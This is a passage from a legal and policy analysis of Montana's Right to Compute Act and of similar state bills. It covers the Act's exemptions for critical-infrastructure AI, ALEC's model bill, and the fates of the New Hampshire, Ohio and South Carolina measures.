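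Some of Montana's exclusions are closer to a set of industry requests than to Colorado's law. In December 2024, the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce published *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*. They asked Colorado to exempt systems that improve completed human work or perform preparatory tasks, and to change the chatbot exemption to refer to an "acceptable use policy" and "unlawful" content. Montana's amendment, about two months later, contained both exemptions and the chatbot wording.

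That doesn't prove the groups wrote Montana's clause. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) already contained the exemption for improving completed human work, and Montana's reference to chatbots that generate "other content" appears in neither Colorado's law nor the groups' proposals. The four exempt tasks go back further, to the European Union's AI Act. Whoever prepared the amendment most likely worked from language, partly shaped by industry, that was then circulating among several states.

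Montana also dropped an important safeguard. Colorado excluded spreadsheets, chatbots and the other listed technologies "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, so a chatbot that screened job applicants would still have been high-risk. Montana exempts the technologies it lists however much depends on them. This conflicts with the Act's list of facilities, which includes broadband infrastructure, because an AI system that manages a broadband network could be an excluded "networking" technology.

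### A dam and a water plant

A regulated dam in Montana might use a learning system that reads river gauges and weather forecasts, then opens and closes the spillway gates by itself. The dam would be a critical infrastructure facility, and the AI would control at least part of it, but it is unclear whether releasing water is a consequential decision.

A decision to open a dam's gate is certainly consequential in ordinary English, because a bad release could flood the people downstream. The operator would probably fail if it argued that "consequential decision" is a term from consumer law and that opening a gate doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan. Montana took the term without Colorado's definition, and reading that definition back in would leave section 4 covering almost nothing, since AI that runs machinery rarely makes decisions of that kind. The operator would have a better argument if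 the system only kept the reservoir at a level that engineers had chosen, because that might be a "narrow procedural task."

So the duty probably applies to a system that decides on the dam's water releases by itself. The operator must then write a reasonable policy, unless a federal plan already suffices, but doesn't have to give staff a way to override the AI. The introduced bill would have required that override and a yearly test of the plan for running the dam without AI, whether or not the system's decisions were "consequential."

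If the operators of a city water plant ask a commercial chatbot how much chlorine to add and then set the pump themselves, the duty almost certainly doesn't apply, because the chatbot advises them but doesn't control the plant. The state could argue that the chatbot controls the plant "in part" if the operators always follow its advice. Even if that argument succeeded, the exclusion for natural-language systems would apply, provided the chatbot has the usual acceptable use policy. Such a policy wouldn't prevent a wrong chlorine dose, because it addresses unlawful content rather than bad advice.

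The answer is less certain if the city connects the same chatbot to the pumps and lets it set the dose. An AI system would then control part of the plant, and its decision could make people ill. The state could argue that the exclusion covers technology for informing people or generating content, and that running pumps is a different purpose. The city could reply that the system still communicates in natural language, answers questions and has the required policy, and that legislators left out Colorado's exception for important decisions. The state's reading is more sensible, but the text doesn't clearly support it.

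The definition of a deployer covers "an individual, company, or other organization," which is probably broad enough to include the city. Excluding public bodies would also exempt many of the water plants on the facilities list. The city might still deny that it is a deployer, because the Act has a separate term, "government entity," for cities and counties.

The acceptable use condition could burden users of open-source software, even though the bill's sponsor wanted to protect open-source developers. Suppose the plant runs an open model on its own computers, and the model comes with no use policy. The exclusion wouldn't cover that model, though it would cover a commercial chatbot that did the same job and came with a policy. The plant could probably fix this by writing a short policy of its own, since the Act doesn't specify who must write it.

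### Reports of a shutdown rule that isn't in the law

Some descriptions of the Act still include the requirement that Zolnikov removed. The Journal of Cyber Policy carried one example, a press release for RightToCompute.ai issued on April 21, 2025, almost two months after the committee vote. The release said the Act required operators to have a way to shut the AI down and put people back in charge, and to review their risk management every year. It also said the Act's test required a compelling interest "in public health or safety," another phrase that legislators had removed. The release was evidently based on the bill as introduced.

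Western Montana News repeated both safety claims in *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* and called the supposed safeguards "mandatory safety protocols." The error makes the Act look like more of a compromise than it is. The press release presented the supposed safeguards as a balance between innovation and safety.

The mistake is easy to repeat because the bill's official short title still reads "Creating the Right to Compute Act and requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure." LegiScan shows that title beside the notice that the bill passed, and the tracker by Olness and Dietrich still used it in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), an entry in a database of technology laws, describes the shutdown provisions and lists the bill as "under deliberation."

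Even the final page of the enrolled bill can mislead readers. The Montana Legislature printed the full title there with the old words "shutdown capabilities" crossed out, but copying the text removes the strikethrough. The copied title reads "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy," which seems to require both.

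## Which states copied the Act, and what became of their bills?

No other state appears to have enacted a right-to-compute law like Montana's by early December 2026. Legislators in at least four other states introduced right-to-compute measures, but only New Hampshire's HB 1124 passed even one chamber.

| State | Measure | Whom it binds | Duty on operators of AI-controlled infrastructure | Status in early December 2026 |
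|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | State and local government, including the legislature | Develop a risk management policy | In force |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | State and local government, including the legislature | None | House rejected it on January 7, 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | State and local government, including the legislature | None | Senate shelved it on May 14, 2026 |
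| Ohio | HB 392 | State agencies and local governments, but not the legislature | Implement a risk management policy | Left committee on June 10, 2026; no floor vote reported |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Government bodies | Have a risk management policy | Died in committee when the session ended |

### ALEC's model bill

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) did the most to promote Montana's idea. Its more than 2,000 members are mainly state legislators who favor limited government and free markets. They develop model bills with companies through ALEC's task forces. In August 2025, ALEC adopted a model bill based on Montana's law. According to the R Street Institute, its fellow Thierer hoped the bill would encourage other states to "counter the fear-based narratives" about AI.

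ALEC's model repeats Montana's operative sentence word for word, including the ambiguous clause about infringing fundamental rights. A state that copies the model therefore leaves unclear what a challenger has to prove, as Montana did. The model also gives the same four examples of a compelling government interest.

The biggest difference is that ALEC's model bill leaves out the duty on companies that let AI run infrastructure such as a dam. The bill still lists a risk management policy among the compelling reasons for regulating, so a state that adopted it could require such policies later.

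ALEC doesn't explain the omission. One likely reason is that Montana's duty depends on whether an AI system makes a "consequential decision," a phrase from Colorado's AI law. ALEC's guide for legislators, *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), objects to rules for "so-called 'consequential decisions'" and calls Colorado's regulations heavy-handed. Promoting a bill that used the same phrase to decide who had to comply would conflict with that position.

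ALEC also made the model easy to adapt. Montana's legislature relied on the state's guarantees of property and free expression, while the model lists property and leaves a blank for other rights. ALEC tells states to put the law among their statutes on regulatory takings, as Montana did, but leaves out Montana's instruction that those statutes apply to the law.

The toolkit lists the right to compute first among its recommended policies and credits Montana with helping to inspire the model. Morabito said the right was not "a blank check for technology companies or bad actors," since governments could still act against fraud, harmful deepfakes and data center nuisances. The model's text supports this, but those are the easy cases. The model matters most for rules with other purposes, such as saving electricity.

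The toolkit next recommends a model law against taxes that single out AI, including taxes on the computing power used to train or run it. Montana's legislators left a gap when they struck "fee" from their list of government actions, and a state that adopted both model laws would close part of it.

Only New Hampshire's HB 1124 clearly follows ALEC's model. Ohio's sponsors introduced HB 392 in July 2025, before ALEC adopted the model, and both Ohio's and South Carolina's bills include the operator duty that ALEC dropped.

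### New Hampshire's amendment

Ammon, the New Hampshire sponsor, became interested in the subject partly through cryptocurrency, as Zolnikov had. Pluribus News reported that in 2025 Ammon also sponsored a bill to let the state treasurer invest up to 10% of public funds in bitcoin.

His constitutional amendment, CACR 6, was two sentences long. The first, as printed in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), provided that individuals' right to use "computation resources" "shall not be infringed." The second barred "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations" that "unreasonably burden this right."

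The amendment had no definitions and no compelling-interest test. Its first sentence sounds absolute, but its second seems to allow any reasonable burden, which would be a much weaker protection than Montana's. A court would have had to reconcile the two. If New Hampshire had adopted a separate electricity rate for very large users, like the one Zolnikov has promised in Montana, a company might also have used the amendment's word "rates" to challenge it as discriminatory, though the company would first have had to show that a right of "individuals" covers companies.

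The House Judiciary Committee held the amendment over for most of 2025, then voted 17-0 against it on November 12. Representative Paul Berch explained the committee's reasons in the New Hampshire General Court's *House Record* (2025). Members feared that the lack of clear definitions would lead to extensive litigation, and that people might bring "harassment suits" over the cost of internet service. They asked whether the amendment could weaken efforts to protect children online, or even give predators a constitutional defense. They also noted that a mistake in the constitution would be very hard to correct.

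Bob Lynn, one of the amendment's three sponsors, sat on that committee. Since no member voted for the amendment, he either opposed it or didn't vote. The full House rejected it by voice vote on January 7, 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6* (2025).

### New Hampshire's statute

Ammon already had a replacement, HB 1124, which was an ordinary statute that a later legislature could amend. It included definitions, and its exception for harmful deepfakes mentioned minors. The bill met most of the committee's objections, whether or not Ammon designed it to.

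The text in New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026) is close to ALEC's model but makes an important improvement to its legal test. The model's test covers government action restricting computing "which infringes" on fundamental rights. HB 1124 instead forbade governments to restrict computing "or otherwise infringe" those rights without a compelling reason, so someone challenging a rule wouldn't first have to prove a constitutional violation. The bill also added privacy to property and free expression as a basis for the right to compute.

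The drafting was less careful elsewhere. HB 1124 limited its definition of "government action" to restrictions on "common or intended use," but never used "government action" outside that definition. A New Hampshire court might therefore have applied the test to restrictions on unusual uses of a computer too.

Advocacy groups from outside New Hampshire supplied much of the support for HB 1124. Morabito (2026) made Thierer's argument about the burden of proof to the House committee in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, Chinault, writing for the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, said the bill would prevent bans on lawful computing "based solely on scale, energy use, or computational intensity."

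Chinault also repeated the argument that a right to compute protects small firms and students. But a ban based on energy use would threaten data centers, not a student's laptop. He was more persuasive on enforcement, suggesting an added section on how people could dispute a violation. Neither Montana's Act nor ALEC's model has one.

Residents who submitted written testimony mostly opposed the bill. FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) lists 18 submissions to the House committee. Twelve of the 13 opponents gave New Hampshire addresses, but only one of the four supporters did. NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) has a larger tally, with 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favor. People who feel strongly are the most likely to write to a committee, so the tally can't be treated as a poll. It also doesn't record why opponents objected.

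The House committee still approved the bill 15-0, and the House passed it on March 11, 2026. ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action, told senators in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the House vote was unanimous, but it was a voice vote with no recorded count.

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 21 and later voted 5-0 to send it to interim study. The full Senate agreed by voice vote on May 14. Interim study lets a committee keep examining a bill, but in the second year of New Hampshire's two-year session it ends the bill's chance of passing. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) lists the bill as not having become law.

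The official docket, New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), gives no reason why five senators shelved a bill that 15 House members had just endorsed. The residents' opposition may have mattered, but the House committee had faced it too.

### Ohio's version

Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou introduced Ohio's HB 392 on July 7, 2025. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* argued that the bill was important because Ohio is "a major industrial and technology state." The network supports free-market think tanks around the country.

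The bill that left committee, the Ohio General Assembly's *Am. H. B. No. 392*, would bind state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature. This exclusion avoids a weakness in Montana's Act, which is meant to limit the legislature even though the legislature can override it with any later statute. It also means Ohio legislators would have no duty to justify their own AI laws.

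Although the Ohio bill exempts the legislature, it may still limit some statutes, because it forbids an agency to "enforce" any law that restricts computing without a compelling reason. If Ohio already had a statute limiting some use of AI, a company might argue that no agency could enforce it unless it met that test. A court would probably hesitate to let a bill that exempts the legislature block a statute the legislature had passed.

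Ohio's bill also protects developing and deploying computing tools, while Montana's Act covers owning and using them. But Ohio's test requires a restriction to be narrowly tailored, not "demonstrably necessary," and it lists more compelling interests. Those interests could allow a city to set rules for its own employees' use of AI, or a state agency to act to keep critical infrastructure running reliably.

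Ohio's bill imposes a considerably stronger infrastructure duty than Montana's Act. An operator would have to implement a policy before the AI system starts work or within a reasonable time afterwards. The policy would have to conform to a recognized framework, whereas a Montana operator only has to consider one. Ohio's bill also doesn't use the term "consequential decision" and has no exemption for chatbots. It would clearly cover a system that decides by itself when to open a dam's gates, if the dam counts as critical infrastructure. However, the bill contains no shutdown requirement and no penalty.

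Ohio's bill and Montana's law both cite an international standard numbered "4200," apparently a mistake for 42001. ALEC's model doesn't mention the standard, so Ohio's drafters almost certainly worked from Montana's text.

### The testimony in Ohio

The committee held five hearings between October 2025 and June 2026. Supporters far outnumber opponents on the witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 392*. They included the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, Americans for Prosperity, the Buckeye Institute and the R Street Institute. The only registered opponent was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, an environmental group.

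Three other witnesses registered as interested parties, including Caden Rosenbaum of the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) called the bill "an excellent first start" but asked for two changes.

The first concerned harmful content made with AI. The bill made protection from such content a compelling interest but didn't specify who could be held responsible, and Reason feared laws that would punish AI companies for what their customers did. Montana's "actual knowledge" requirement partly addresses this problem, and Ohio's sponsors could have copied it.

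Reason also objected to the exception for public nuisances. It warned that hostile local governments could wait until a company had built a data center and then pass ordinances to raise its energy rates or extract money from it. This worry is better founded in Ohio than in Montana, because Montana's exception covers "common law" nuisances, which courts have defined over centuries, whereas a city can often declare something a public nuisance by ordinance. But a city that relied on the exception would still have to show that its rule was narrowly tailored, which would be hard if the ordinance simply took money from a quiet data center.

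The amended bill makes neither change. The content clause still doesn't specify who is responsible, and the nuisance exception remains. That exception refers to "remediating" nuisances, while Montana's also covers preventing them. An Ohio county that wanted to stop a noisy data center before it opened would have a weaker case than a Montana county, though it could argue that it had another compelling interest.

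The committee approved the amended bill on June 10, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). As of November 22, the House's own page listed no later hearing. The two-year session closes at the end of the year, so HB 392 will die unless both chambers pass it in December.

### South Carolina, Idaho and South Dakota

South Carolina's bill never got out of its first committee. Representatives Guffey, Pope and Oremus filed it in December 2025. South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2025) records no action after the bill's referral to the House Labor, Commerce and Industry Committee in January. The bill's title, as given in South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4657* (2025), mentions risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure, so the sponsors kept the part of Montana's law that ALEC dropped.

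The state's two-year session has since ended. Supporters will have to file the bill again once the legislature returns in January 2027, under the rule described by the South Carolina Association of Counties (2026).

Idaho's attempt is less well documented. In September 2025, Lee and Castro's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* named Idaho as one of three states "advancing" such laws. A few months later, Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reported that Idaho's measure had failed in committee. Idaho's legislature normally adjourns in the spring, so the measure had probably already failed when Lee and Castro wrote.

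Gizmodo also named South Dakota among the states considering a right to compute, but gave no bill number. In the 2026 session, the state's legislators instead passed a law confirming local governments' power over data centers. They argued mostly about whether to subsidize data centers. One proposal, Senate Bill 135, titled "Data Center Bill of Rights for Citizens", prohibited tax exemptions for them. Senator Casey Crabtree offered a similar bill without that prohibition, and a Senate committee rejected his bill 5-4, according to Rapid City Post's *Data center restrictions earn lawmaker endorsement as fight continues over tax incentives*.

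### The turn against data centers

The bills came up as data centers were becoming unpopular. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building one in their area. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, compared 308 earlier bills on data centers with 473 from the 2026 legislatures. The share that created or increased incentives fell from about 32% to 11%, and almost 90% of the newer bills dealt with problems that data centers cause. Bernard tracks these bills for an environmental justice group and had to judge what counted as an incentive, but the drop is too large for a few debatable cases to explain.

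Few of the bills passed. By the end of July, legislatures had approved 47 measures, of which 16 imposed new regulations and nine cut back existing incentives. Maine's legislature voted for a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. In September, California's Governor Newsom signed seven data center laws, mostly about the environment and consumers (Ortiz, 2026, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*). The same month, a federal bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades won a vote of 417 to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*).

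There is little evidence that the backlash killed the right-to-compute bills. The only legislators who left detailed reasons were the New Hampshire committee members who rejected CACR 6, and they objected to its wording and the risk of lawsuits, not to data centers. Idaho's measure probably failed before most of the backlash.

In early March 2026, a New Hampshire House committee recommended against a bill to prohibit data center construction in the state, according to LegiPlex's *New Hampshire 2026 Regular Session All Bills* (2026). A committee endorsed HB 1124 the next day.

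Most state AI bills fail anyway. By ALEC's count, legislators introduced well over 1,000 in 2025, and about 118 became law. If a right-to-compute bill had the same chance of passing as any other AI bill, roughly 12%, five such bills would all fail about half the time.

The backlash could still explain some of the delay in 2026, though this is only a guess from the timing. Ohio's House leaders had a bill ready for the floor five months before an election and may not have wanted their members to vote on anything that looked like a favor to data centers.

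The two kinds of bill do conflict, though. Bernard found that state legislators were giving local governments more zoning power over data centers, or requiring them to use it. A right-to-compute law makes that power harder to use. He also found that state bills rarely mentioned objections to AI itself and dealt mainly with the buildings. Sponsors who try again in 2027 could therefore exempt zoning rules for large data centers and still protect people who run software at home, but they would lose most of the argument that the law attracts investment.
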